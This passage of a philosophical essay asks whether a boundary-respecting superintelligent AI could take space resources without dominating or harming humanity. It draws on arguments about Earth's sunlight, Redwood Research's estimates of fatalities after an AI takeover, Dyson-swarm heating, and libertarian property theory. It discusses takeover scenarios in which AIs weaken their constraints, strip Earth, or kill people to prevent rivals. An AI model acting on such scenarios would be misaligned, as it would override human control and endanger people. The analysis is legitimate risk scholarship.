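One objection is that an AI that never breaks the rule *can't* interfere with people, whatever weapons it has, so it doesn't dominate them. Sparrow accepts that people's freedom might survive if the AI's design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them, but doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a mind with them would count as a genuine agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, finds the doubt about agency unconvincing, because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and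 are still agents. Luck adds that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to hope that God does not exist, since a perfectly good God would have even more power over us. Some people will happily accept that conclusion, but the comparison does suggest that domination by a reliably good being is less bad than domination by a human master.

Republican theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary. On one view, power is not arbitrary if effective rules that everyone knows reliably control it. A boundary rule that never failed would pass this test for the acts it covers. On another view, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, so a boundary rule fails unless they can still enforce or change it.

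Even on the more lenient view, a perfect rule allows a good deal of domination. It doesn't stop the AI from evicting a tenant when the lease ends, refusing to renew an electricity contract or buying the only newspaper in town. Because the rule permits these acts, nothing controls the AI's power to do them.

### A rule that nobody can enforce

Some philosophers think that domination matters only because it makes interference more likely. They would ignore the kindly master's status and ask how likely he is to stay kind. In the AI's case, they would ask how likely the rule is to fail.

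If the chance of failure is *h* each year, the chance that the rule survives *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. With *h* at one in a thousand, the rule has a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 37% chance of surviving a millennium. For a 99% chance of lasting a millennium, *h* would have to be about one in 100,000. If the risk instead starts at one in a thousand and halves every century, the chance that the rule *never* fails is about 87%.

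Ordinary safety rules fail far more often than this, and people survive because they notice the failures and correct them, for example by grounding the aircraft or sacking the manager. While the AI still depends on Earth, people can correct a failure by switching off its computers or stopping its supplies. Once it no longer depends on Earth, a single failure could be final, and the AI may have its own reasons to weaken the rule.

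Someone might also edit the rule. If engineers at the AI's company can change it, everyone else depends on those engineers and on whoever can bribe or arrest them. Preventing anyone from changing the rule would make any mistake in it permanent. Sparrow sees the same difficulty in making an AI's motives unchangeable, because the AI's idea of people's interests might then drift away from what people themselves think their interests are.

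Reinterpreting a boundary is harder to notice than editing the AI's code, because the code stays the same while the law around it changes. If a parliament decides that minerals under farms belong to the state, an AI that respects boundaries and used to need the farmers' consent to mine them now needs only a minister's.

Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that a formal right to override a ruler is worth little without the practical ability to use it, which weakens the case for the obvious remedy, an emergency override. Theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A committee with a veto over the AI's plans would first have to understand them and then find a way to stop machines a hundred million kilometres away.

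### What could keep people safe

The rule may hold. Gallow found that agents tend to protect their current desires, and this tendency would work in people's favour provided the AI wants to keep the rule rather than merely tolerating it. Such an AI would guard against its own errors and check its copies for them, and it would have a great deal of intelligence to apply to the task.

People's rights to land may also be enough for a decent life. If they keep the surface of the Earth, they keep the sunlight that falls on it, and nobody can price them out of its soil and water. But if individuals sell their land, their grandchildren can't buy it back. Governments could forbid sales to AI. The Philippine constitution already bars foreigners from owning land, with narrow exceptions, and a similar law about AI would almost entirely close the first channel of power. It would have to pass early, before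 the AI could afford to lobby against it.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that is selfish, acquisitive and stronger than people, and gives reasons to hope that even such an AI would limit how much it robs them or trade with them instead. If there are several such AIs and people can move between them, an AI that robs people too heavily drives them to a rival and loses future income. If people are trapped with a single AI, it still takes some but not all of what they make, because it benefits from what they will produce later. People can also make robbery unprofitable by threatening to produce no more than they need to survive.

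The threat of a general strike works only on an AI that wants what people produce. If human output is a millionth of the AI's income, a strike would cost it only that millionth. Robbing everyone would gain it no more than that, so it has little to fear from people and little reason to rob them. It could still harm them for some other reason, such as a belief that they might one day build a rival.

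Defence might take fewer resources than attack, as seems to be the case for rockets trying to escape through debris. This is plausible for people scattered among the asteroids, who could hide or move, but much less so for a planet, which can't dodge and whose position anyone can calculate centuries ahead. Earth's atmosphere would stop small projectiles but not thousand-tonne ones.

Several powers of similar strength would help more. If two AIs sell electricity, neither can force a country to give in by refusing to renew its contract, and a threat from one gives people a reason to ally with the other. In Pettit's metaphor, there is another door with a different doorkeeper. This protection lasts only if neither AI outgrows the other and they don't agree to divide up their customers.

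Finally, trade might make people extraordinarily rich. If the AI's output were a million times today's world output, a royalty of just 0.01% would give people a hundred times what the whole world now produces. Many would probably think this a good bargain, even though they would own only a ten-thousandth of the economy and have no way to enforce the payment.

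## Whether space is abundant enough to make the taking harmless

People who say that space is big enough for everyone often conflate two claims: that an AI will leave Earth alone because it can get so much more elsewhere, and that if it does, it can take everything else without harming people. Either claim could be true without the other. An AI might dismantle Earth even if nobody would ever have missed the distant galaxies, or it might leave Earth alone but take things that people would miss very much.

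### Leaving Earth and never looking back

The physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, argues that people and AIs have nothing to fight over, because humans can live only in a thin layer of oxygen around one small planet, while machines can live almost anywhere. He expects AIs to leave Earth "and never look back", as most people's ancestors left the East African Rift Valley.

There is a good case that space is abundant enough to make the taking harmless. Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light and has about three millionths of the Sun's mass. It is also an awkward place for machines to work, because half of it is dark at any moment, the air corrodes metal, and rockets burn a lot of fuel to leave. And the eight billion people who live here would object to anyone dismantling it.

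But Earth also makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI looking for metal and silicon near the Sun would hardly overlook it. The Rift Valley is not a reassuring comparison either. Most of humanity moved away, but people still farm there, and Kenya gets a large share of its electricity from the steam underneath.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer Tipler by name with a similar point. However much energy there is elsewhere, an indifferent AI would leave Earth alone only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded. They find it implausible that stripping Earth would be a net loss, since each square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10^8 joules of energy in living things. Across all the world's land, living things hold about 1.5 × 10^22 joules, as much as the Sun emits in 40 millionths of a second. That is very little by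 comparison, but even a small net gain would be reason enough for an AI that doesn't care about people to take it.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives two further reasons to doubt that an indifferent AI would spare people. An AI that enclosed the Sun would freeze life on Earth even if no machine ever landed here. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could become its rival, so the first might prefer to get rid of them.

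The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), compares leaving Earth its sunlight to Bernard Arnault, the head of a luxury-goods company, giving you $77. That is about the same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but he won't, because he has no particular wish to. His whole fortune would cover only about two billion such gifts, and there are far more than two billion things he might spend $77 on.

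Some readers objected that Arnault does give to charity. One suggested a fairer comparison, in which he takes over your small company, which earned you $77 a year, and builds it into a $170 billion business. You ask to keep the $77 so that you don't starve, and most people would expect him to agree. That expectation seems right, but it relies on Arnault having some ordinary human sympathy, and Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that has none.

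Yudkowsky expects market pressure to prevent AIs from being so easygoing that they stop after a few gigawatts. A company whose AI went off into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would call it a failure and build another. Even if most AIs stopped early, one that didn't could take all the sunlight.

### Whether people could pay for their sunlight

People might hope to buy their sunlight by trading with the AI. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

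| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. Suppose instead that Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, and they swap 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Both countries still get what they want, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

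Trade has saved Freedonia one hour. If it could seize Sylvania's fields and save three hours by farming them, it would gain more by seizing the fields than by trading. Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading, but it doesn't show whether trading is better than taking. It also doesn't guarantee that the weaker party can earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work often no longer earned enough to pay for their hay.

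Rough figures suggest that people would struggle to outbid an AI for Earth's sunlight. If the AI could turn a third of it into electricity, it would get about 5 × 10^17 kilowatt-hours a year. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would be worth $25 quadrillion, or 250 times current annual world output. If a swarm of collectors made electricity a thousand times cheaper, people could buy the sunlight for a quarter of world output, but only if the AI would still pay roughly today's prices for what people make.

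Bare survival would require much less. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that sold people only that much could keep them all alive in sealed shelters on a planet without forests.

### A very small amount of concern

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a comment on Soares's post that an AI that cared about people only slightly might still spare them, because it would lose so little by doing so. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. The largest loss from keeping Earth habitable would come from delaying the AI's expansion by perhaps a month. By Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies become unreachable, a month's delay would lose the AI one part in 60 billion of them.

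A trillionth of the world's income is $100 a year. Humanity spends far more than that on protecting wild animals, and on honouring gods that most of the people paying don't believe in. Christiano argues that minds tend to have many untidy preferences, so it would be rash to be sure that an AI had no concern at all for the people who made it.

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but this might not protect actual humans. People who wanted to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and could change nature so much that little of the original remained. An AI fond of humans might likewise replace them with something it liked better. Soares therefore thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about actual people is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

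Both are partly right. Very little concern would be enough, but only if it were for living people as they are. Nobody knows how likely that is, and in September 2024 *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* still described the dispute as unresolved.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about an 85% chance that they had at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or because someone else would reward them for it, and about a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. Together these give a roughly 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough to stop industrial growth from killing most people. After adding other dangers, such as killings during the takeover itself, Redwood Research still expects about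 half of all people to die. The notes present these figures as guesses.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that an AI would kill billions of people and spare the rest. Its concern for humans would have to be strong enough to keep it from causing human extinction but too weak to make it mind billions of deaths. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or no survivors.

An AI's slight concern for people protects them least when it is racing other AIs. Pausing for a month could lose it a large share of the Sun, even though the AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from the same delay. Impatience also weakens this protection. An AI that cares only slightly might also choose whichever way of keeping people alive uses the fewest resources. Redwood Research estimates that preserving Earth would take under a billionth of an AI's resources, and that keeping people only as software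 might take a trillionth.

### When the AI keeps the rule

Most of this dispute concerns an AI that is free to take Earth. A boundary-respecting AI, by assumption, keeps off people's bodies, homes and land, however valuable they are to it. This doesn't require the AI to care about anyone, or people to outbid it for what they already own. Freedonia can no longer seize Sylvania's fields, so it can only trade with Sylvania or leave it alone.

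Tipler's conclusion is largely right for an AI that respects human boundaries, but because of that respect, not the size of the universe. Such an AI would keep off Earth's farms even if Earth were the only planet. However, one of Soares's objections still applies. Sunlight comes from outside every human boundary, and an AI could cut it off without landing on Earth.

Slight concern for people still matters, because it could lead the AI to leave them more than they already own. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could, at little sacrifice, ensure humanity's survival and whatever flourishing is possible within the resources it allots to people. How good that future would be depends on how much the AI allots.

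### A thousand times as much for everyone

In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, asks what happens to rivalry if total resources suddenly grow a thousandfold. He thinks abundance could make people and states much more willing to share. The title combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", the economist's term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

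Suppose two parties each hold half of a stock of resources, and after the stock grows, one party takes 90% of the new total. If the stock grew by 50%, the other party has 30% of what it started with, but if it grew a thousandfold, the other party has 200 times what it started with.

The temptation to grab more also shrinks if the parties value resources *logarithmically*, meaning that every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. *Linear* valuation counts every extra dollar equally. If resources expand a thousandfold, an even split gives each party about 10 doublings, while taking 90% gives about 10.8. Drexler argues that risking a war for an extra 0.8 of a doubling makes little sense.

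The table shows the probability of success above which a grab for 90% is better than an even split, assuming that a party whose grab fails ends up with only what it had at the start.

| Growth in total resources | If value is logarithmic | If value is linear |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 29% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 56% |

If failure meant a ruinous war, all of these figures would be higher. The argument therefore works well for two nervous governments that mostly want their citizens to be rich. It works much less well for an AI that values resources linearly, or for one that is nearly certain to succeed, since a 92% threshold doesn't deter an actor with a 99% chance of success. An AI that mines asteroids may be that certain, because it crosses no boundary that people would fight to defend and there might be nobody able to stop it.

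Drexler also argues for a reasonable division of the gains, so he doesn't show that one party could take everything without harm. If the AI takes all the growth, people are left with what they started with, however large the growth. A later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, adds that the value people place on power over others remains a problem. It says that good enough defences could stop one party's wealth from threatening another's security, but leaves the details for further work.

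### What twenty galaxies are worth

Suppose an AI takes nearly the whole affectable universe but leaves people a billionth of it, or about 20 galaxies. If the affectable universe has 10^22 stars, roughly the middle of Ord's range, people would have 10^13 stars, or a thousand for each of ten billion people.

To compare the two ways of valuing this, treat every star as a copy of the Sun and measure resources by energy. Let *e* be the sunlight that falls on Earth, *E* the output of all 10^22 stars, and *x* what people end up with. On the logarithmic view, the share of the possible gain that people get is

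*V* = log(*x*/*e*) / log(*E*/*e*).

On the linear view it is almost exactly *x*/*E*.

| What people get | Linear value | Logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 50% | 99% |
| A billionth, or about 20 galaxies | 0.0000001% | 71% |
| One star like the Sun | Almost nothing | 30% |
| Only the sunlight that falls on Earth | Almost nothing | 0% |

The percentages in the last column depend on the starting point. If we start from the energy people use today, about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth, a billionth is worth 75% and Earth's sunlight alone is worth 11%.

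The logarithmic view fits how most people think about their own wealth, though even that may overstate how much they would want. Few people would feel poor with a thousand stars, and the later *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* notes that someone living on $100,000 a year would care much more about getting a second $100,000 than about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million.

The linear view fits people who think each additional happy life adds as much good as the last, since twice the energy can support twice as many lives. Bostrom's figure for lives lost every second relies on it. Soares leans the same way. He treats whether humanity ends up with an asteroid or a star as minor compared with securing the cosmic endowment. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls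 distant galaxies. Soares guessed they would change their minds on reflection, but gave no evidence.

These views lead to opposite decisions. Suppose people could choose between a guaranteed billionth of everything and a gamble with a 1% chance of everything and a 99% chance of keeping only Earth. On the linear view, the gamble is ten million times better. On the logarithmic view, the guaranteed billionth is worth 71% of the value of getting everything, and the gamble is worth 1%. If someone made this choice for everyone, taking the gamble would horrify many people and refusing it would horrify a few.

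An AI that wants as many stars as possible would lose almost nothing by leaving people a billionth of them, which would still be a generous share because space is so abundant. But if it leaves them only Earth, people lose almost all of the possible gain on both views, so abundance doesn't make taking everything else harmless.

People who want only a good life on Earth, which is a reasonable thing to want, may lose nothing for the next few thousand years if an AI takes the resources in space. Those who also want their descendants to survive do have something to lose, because the Sun will eventually destroy life on Earth, as Tipler's essay notes at the start. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably boil the oceans in about a billion years. People would then need help, or somewhere else to go.

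### Shade and heat

Collectors around the Sun can harm people on Earth without touching them. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) calculates how a sphere of solar panels would affect Earth's temperature. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, small spheres inside Earth's orbit get too hot to work well or interfere too much with Earth's sunlight. Large spheres outside Earth's orbit keep the panels cool but would heat Earth by 140 degrees Celsius, because Earth cools itself by radiating heat into a cold sky and the sphere would make that sky warmer.

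Peters finds a compromise in a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees. It would use 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon.

The $77 in Yudkowsky's comparison therefore accounts for leaving a gap that lets sunlight through to Earth, but not for controlling the heat. An AI that used Peters's design and stopped at 4% would give up 96% of the Sun's output, the equivalent of $163 billion of Arnault's fortune. An AI that could aim its waste heat away from Earth would give up far less.

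Waste heat also complicates Soares's warning that life on Earth would freeze. If a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly, Earth would receive as much energy as it does now, but all of it as infrared. On a simple energy balance, the planet would average about 5°C, compared with 15°C today. It would be dark, and plants would die because they can't live on infrared. Earth would freeze if the AI aimed the heat elsewhere or sent the energy out of the solar system as radio waves, a possibility that *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) mentions.

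The damage could also come from many AIs at once. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) suggests that a swarm of collectors could arise without a central plan, as many independent groups kept adding to it. Suppose a thousand operators each block 0.01% of Earth's sunlight and send their waste heat elsewhere. Each would cool Earth by a few hundredths of a degree at most, too little for anyone to notice. Together they would block nearly 10%, far more than enough for an ice age. A rule that applied to each operator separately might allow what every one of them did.

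### Sunlight that hasn't arrived yet

Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach Earth. The boundary rule doesn't clearly forbid an AI from intercepting it on the way, though it seems obvious that this shouldn't be allowed.

On Critch's definition, something violates a person's boundary if it affects the inside without going through the layer that normally lets things in. People would notice a dimmer Sun through their eyes and skin, which are part of that layer. If crops failed, the resulting hunger would be no more a boundary violation than hunger in any other famine. davidad thought destroying all of someone's food sources was almost surely not a boundary violation, and nearly all food depends on sunlight.

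Property law doesn't settle the question either. Many legal systems let landowners sue a neighbour whose smoke or heat drifts onto their land, but they are much less likely to help someone who has lost sunlight. The owners of the shaded pool in Miami Beach lost their case. An AI that based its idea of property on such cases might conclude that it must not warm Earth by three degrees but may block its sunlight.

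Water law is a better model for sunlight. Under English common law, people who own land along a river may make reasonable use of the water, but they can't stop it from reaching those downstream. In much of the western United States, whoever first put the water to use has priority over later users. Earth's claim is strong under either principle, because it is downstream of the Sun and living things here have used the light for billions of years. But neither principle gives people a claim to light that misses Earth.

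The Sun's output already varies by about 0.1% over its 11-year cycle, so designers could write this into the rule by requiring all collectors *together* to keep the light and heat reaching Earth within 0.1% of what they would otherwise be. A swarm that radiated its heat evenly could still capture about 0.1% of the Sun's output, and one that aimed its heat could capture much more.

### Taking the Sun apart

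Some people who think about advanced AI expect it to dismantle the Sun. The Sun contains nearly all the matter within four light-years, and it is using up its fuel whether or not anyone collects its light. One prediction is that AI will turn most of the Sun into machines and fuel within 10,000 years.

Pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take about 3 × 10^41 joules, or 25 million years of its output. An AI could get that much energy by fusing less than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the main difficulty is how fast it would have to use it. To finish in 10,000 years, it would have to use energy 2,500 times as fast as the Sun now emits it. If just 1% of that escaped as heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive 25 times as much energy from the work as it now gets from sunlight. To keep people safe, the AI would have to direct its heat very precisely or work far more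 slowly.

People disagree about whether anyone should dismantle the Sun, even if it could be done safely. One reader of the prediction was baffled by how casually others discussed it. This reader argued that many people, probably most, will want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies and to have children who do the same, and found it hard to imagine them voting to dismantle the Sun. Another replied that leaving the Sun alone would waste more resources than anyone ever has, and that people could have an artificial sun that looked exactly like the real one. A third argued that the environmentalist choice is to dismantle the Sun quickly, because an AI can later reassemble matter it has stored but can't recover fuel that has burned.

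Several readers suggested compromises, such as starting with another star or taking only 0.1% of the Sun, which would give an AI about as much matter as Jupiter contains and hardly affect Earth. A more drastic proposal would remove two-thirds of the Sun's mass, leaving a small star that could shine for trillions of years. As the Sun lost mass, Earth's orbit would slowly widen to three times its present size. The remaining star would be about a hundredth as bright as the Sun is now, so Earth would get only about a thousandth of its present sunlight unless the AI moved the planet or built mirrors.

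The artificial sun is the hardest case for the boundary rule. If an AI takes the Sun, which nobody owns, and replaces it with an artificial one that gives Earth the same light at the same times, and something keeps Earth in its orbit, then nothing that crosses anyone's boundary changes. The rule therefore counts the taking as harmless, and some people would be content with it.

People would also depend on the AI for every harvest. Nobody can switch off the real Sun, but whoever ran the artificial one could switch it off or stop maintaining it.

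Others would object even if the lamp could never fail, because they want the actual Sun and not something that resembles it. The AI could use any of 10^22 other stars instead, but for these people that abundance can't make up for losing the Sun.

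## Whether taking unowned resources can wrong humanity

Suppose an AI takes every asteroid, star and galaxy it can reach, but leaves people the Earth, its sunlight and everything they own. Nobody would immediately be poorer, and nobody owned what the AI took, so it is hard to say what anyone has lost.

The foreclosure claim is that when an AI takes most of the unowned resources in space, existing people keep everything they hold, but they and their descendants can no longer decide what happens to most of the reachable universe. Before the taking, people could eventually have settled the Andromeda galaxy, handed it to their machines, kept it as a park or left it alone. Afterwards, the AI chooses. Even if people all agreed on a future, they could decide about little beyond Earth.

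Foreclosure takes a decision from humanity as a whole, much as a government that cancels an election takes one from its voters. Each voter loses almost nothing, because a single vote hardly ever settles the result, but the voters together lose the whole decision. Foreclosure spreads that kind of loss over many generations. The claim doesn't depend on people using the galaxies well, or at all, or on any one person ever being able to decide about Andromeda.

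Whether the loss is also a wrong depends on what the first taker of an unowned thing owes everyone else. Libertarians have written extensively about this. They hold that people own themselves and may take unowned things without asking permission, so their theories are a demanding test of the foreclosure claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* sorts these theories by the condition they place on taking, from none (Murray Rothbard's view) to strict equality (Michael Otsuka's).

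| Theory | What the first taker owes everyone else |
|---|---|
| Rothbard | Nothing |
| Nozick | To leave nobody worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned |
| Sufficiency | To leave enough for a decent life |
| Steiner | To leave equally valuable shares, or pay for the excess |
| Otsuka | To leave others as good an opportunity for well-being as the taker gets |

On the first view, the AI does nothing wrong. But Steiner and Vallentyne (2009) point out in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* that, on this view, it is also not unjust for one person to destroy the world before anyone else has claimed any of it. Few people will want to accept that in order to defend the AI.

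### Enough and as good

The other conditions all derive from one that John Locke proposed in the 17th century. In his *Second Treatise*, Locke argued that people own their labour and come to own whatever they mix it with, "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". Someone who takes a long drink from a river does not harm a neighbour who still has the rest of the river.

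An AI may therefore take an asteroid, and probably a whole galaxy, since about 20 billion others would remain, but it may not take them all. Locke didn't expect the condition to matter much, because "No Mans Labour could subdue, or appropriate all". However, machines that copy themselves could do so.

If the AI leaves people 20 galaxies, the answer is less clear. Locke holds that someone who leaves as much as another person can use has in effect taken nothing. People would need far less than 20 galaxies to live comfortably, but they could use all of them to support as many lives as possible.

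Locke also forbids people to take more than they can use before it spoils. This partly supports the AI's case, because a star that nobody uses burns its fuel without benefiting anyone. But it counts against an AI that claims galaxies only to keep rivals out. Locke says that if someone encloses land and lets its grass rot, anyone else may take the land.

Another of Locke's arguments for enclosure fails here. He argued that farmed land yields at least ten times as much as wild land, so a man who lives off ten farmed acres instead of a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. But an AI that encloses all hundred gives nobody anything unless it shares the harvest. Locke's example of vacant land is also a historical warning, because it was the interior of America, where people already lived.

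Locke makes an exception for land that people hold in common by agreement, which nobody may enclose without the other commoners' consent. If the space treaties amount to such an agreement, the AI needs permission before taking any resources.

### If the galaxy had stayed unowned

Locke's condition seems to forbid too much. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, shows the problem by reasoning backward from the last taking. Suppose Y takes the last free galaxy, leaving none for Z. Y has made Z worse off, so Y acted wrongly. But then X, who took the galaxy before that, left Y with nothing that Y could rightly take, so X acted wrongly too. By the same reasoning, every earlier taking was wrong, including that of the first asteroid.

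Nozick avoids this problem by distinguishing between losing the chance to acquire something and losing the use of something you used freely before, and he counts only the second as a loss that matters. By that standard the AI does very little harm, because the only use people make of other galaxies is to look at them. Even if a probe left today and its descendants enclosed every star in Andromeda, nobody here would see the galaxy go dark for about five million years.

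A common objection to the foreclosure claim is that nobody has a claim to what they could never have used. An example from Nozick supports this objection. Someone finds a substance in an out-of-the-way place, discovers that it cures a disease and takes the whole supply. Nobody else would have found it, so nobody is worse off. However, Nozick adds that as time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found the substance, and that this might limit the finder's rights, for example by restricting bequests. Similarly, he thinks patents should last about as long as it would have taken someone else to invent the thing independently.

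Suppose the AI leaves for Andromeda now, and people would otherwise have left a thousand years later at the same speed. By the patent argument, the AI's exclusive title there should last about a thousand years, because people would have arrived that much later. The title would last longer in more remote galaxies, because the expansion of space would widen the gap between the two arrivals. The AI could say that people would never have come only for the roughly 3,000 galaxies that become unreachable during the delay.

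The objection therefore works only if people would never have expanded into space without this AI. Some people believe that, but it isn't obviously the right comparison, because the AI's makers could have built a different AI that asked first. Nozick admits that choosing the baseline needs more investigation than he gives it, and the answer here depends almost entirely on that choice.

Nozick's theory also limits what owners may do later. The owner of the only island in the area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it, and the owner of the last water hole in the desert may not charge whatever he likes. When the brightening Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, people will be in the sailor's position, and the AI will have to let them into some of its territory. This right to rescue gives them no say in what happens to the other galaxies.

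The later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* reports that G. A. Cohen, a socialist critic of Nozick, objected that the baseline is too low. Owners can meet it by leaving everyone else slightly better off than they would have been, and keep nearly all the benefits. By this standard, an AI could keep the universe if it made each person one dollar better off than they would have been without it.

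### Two galaxies each

*Outer space natural resources and justice*, an Oxford thesis, develops a theory in which people may take natural resources beyond Earth as long as others have a sufficient share. If sufficient means enough for a decent life, Earth alone could meet that condition for a very long time, and the AI could take the rest. Steiner and Vallentyne reject such a low standard. They argue that if there are enough resources for everyone to have a wonderful life, one person may not ruin most of them merely because the remainder would give everyone a decent life.

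Left-libertarians such as Steiner think natural resources belong to everyone in some equal way, because nobody made them. Steiner's account of this view in *Left-Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* (2009) comes close to the foreclosure claim. He argues that whoever takes an unowned thing gains a right to exclude everyone else from it, which removes a freedom the others had. Takers must therefore leave others equivalent resources or compensate them. Once people have taken everything, each owner owes the value of their natural resources to a global fund, and everyone has a claim to an equal share of it.

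Dividing 20 billion galaxies among ten billion people gives each person two. Even at the low end of Ord's range for the number of stars, each person would get about 100 billion stars.

Under Steiner's theory, the AI may still take every star without asking, as long as it pays for the excess. People would become very rich, but they would get money in place of a say in the decision. If foreclosure matters because people lose control, the payment doesn't repair that loss.

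The payment might also be small. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of these views hold that a taker owes the competitive value of the excess, roughly what others would bid for it. If only one AI can reach a galaxy, nobody else will bid, and the galaxy's competitive value is almost nothing. If two AIs can reach it, the bids could be very high. People's compensation would then depend on how many rivals the AI had, which has little to do with what people lost.

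Otsuka's version, in *Libertarianism without inequality*, compares people's lives instead of their resources. It combines self-ownership with equal opportunity for welfare, so someone with a disability is entitled to a larger share of the world. According to the Mises Review, Otsuka thinks Nozick's condition is far too easy to satisfy, because almost everyone does better under private property than in a world where nobody owns land.

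Otsuka's condition gives odd results for an AI. A machine that feels nothing gets no well-being from a galaxy, so on a literal reading it could take every galaxy and still leave people a better opportunity for well-being than its own. If a machine needed a thousand galaxies to be as happy as an ordinary person, it might be entitled to them. The theory wasn't designed for these cases, but they show that we can't use it to judge an AI without knowing whether the AI has any welfare at all.

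Equal shares have critics even when only people are involved. *Libertarianism without inequality*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that Otsuka's condition would require people to check whether each acquisition gave them more opportunity than is fair. The later Stanford entry imagines someone who reaches an island early, farms two-thirds of it, leaves more than enough for a second arrival and is willing to trade. It seems wrong for the second arrival to demand half. An AI could make the same reply if it left people a third of the galaxies, but not if it left them a single planet.

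### Whether a machine can hold title

All of this assumes that the AI can own things. Locke held that the turf a servant cuts belongs to the master. If an AI is more like a servant or a tool than a free person, whatever it mines belongs to the company it works for.

Nozick also asks whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars owns the plot, the planet or the whole universe. He suggests that building a fence would presumably make you the owner of only the fence and the ground under it. Landing a probe on one asteroid would therefore not confer ownership of the galaxy around it, though copies of the probe could go on to work every star. Nozick also wonders whether people who made things without effort would have a weaker claim to them. If so, an AI that finds mining effortless might have a weaker claim to what it mines.

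Steiner addresses the old question of why parents don't own their children if people own what they make. He answers that parents use something no person made, the genetic information that humans inherited from earlier creatures. That limits the parents' rights, which expire when the child becomes an adult.

This answer is much harder to apply to an AI. Its training data is mostly human writing, its chips come from factories, and its makers may have paid for all of it. The silicon came from nature, but so did the iron in a spade, and people can own spades. On Steiner's theory, a being must make its own choices to have rights, but it need not be conscious. Steiner also holds that an owner can't be owned. So if the AI really makes its own choices, it seems that either the makers' title has to end or the AI can never own anything.

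There are practical reasons to grant AIs property anyway. Guive Assadi, interviewed in episode *48* (2026) of the AI safety podcast AXRP, treats property rights as a stable way for agents to coordinate. An AI with something to lose under the existing rules has a reason to keep them. This supports letting an AI own a house or a bank account, but it doesn't follow that the AI should be able to acquire a galaxy by getting there first.

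Steiner and Vallentyne recalculate shares whenever new people arrive. If resources worth *V* belong to *n* people and *m* more appear, each share falls from *V*/*n* to *V*/(*n* + *m*). If AIs counted as people with equal shares, one could copy itself ten billion times and cut every human's share from two galaxies to one. Steiner and Vallentyne's rule for parents would prevent this, because someone who deliberately creates a person has to provide that person's share out of their own. The copies would have to share the original AI's two galaxies.

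If the AI's makers own the resources instead, a few humans close off everyone else's choices. *On Owning Galaxies* criticizes people who expect this to happen peacefully, with shareholders in AI companies one day using their shares to buy moons and galaxies. If galaxies were divided in proportion to shareholdings, someone with a millionth of the stock would get 20,000 of them and most people would get none. The post calls property rights "entries in government databases" and says that a much more powerful AI would have no reason to honour them, just as the Spanish had no need to buy the Aztecs' gold. It adds that a truly benevolent AI would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it arrived.

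Scott Alexander, one of the people the post criticises, replied that property might survive if AIs keep following their developers' written specifications, as a good employee follows instructions. Governments and companies would then keep their existing arrangements, partly because nobody would have had time to replace them. Other readers doubted that current training produces such obedience, or that a company's leaders would let ordinary shareholders share the gains.

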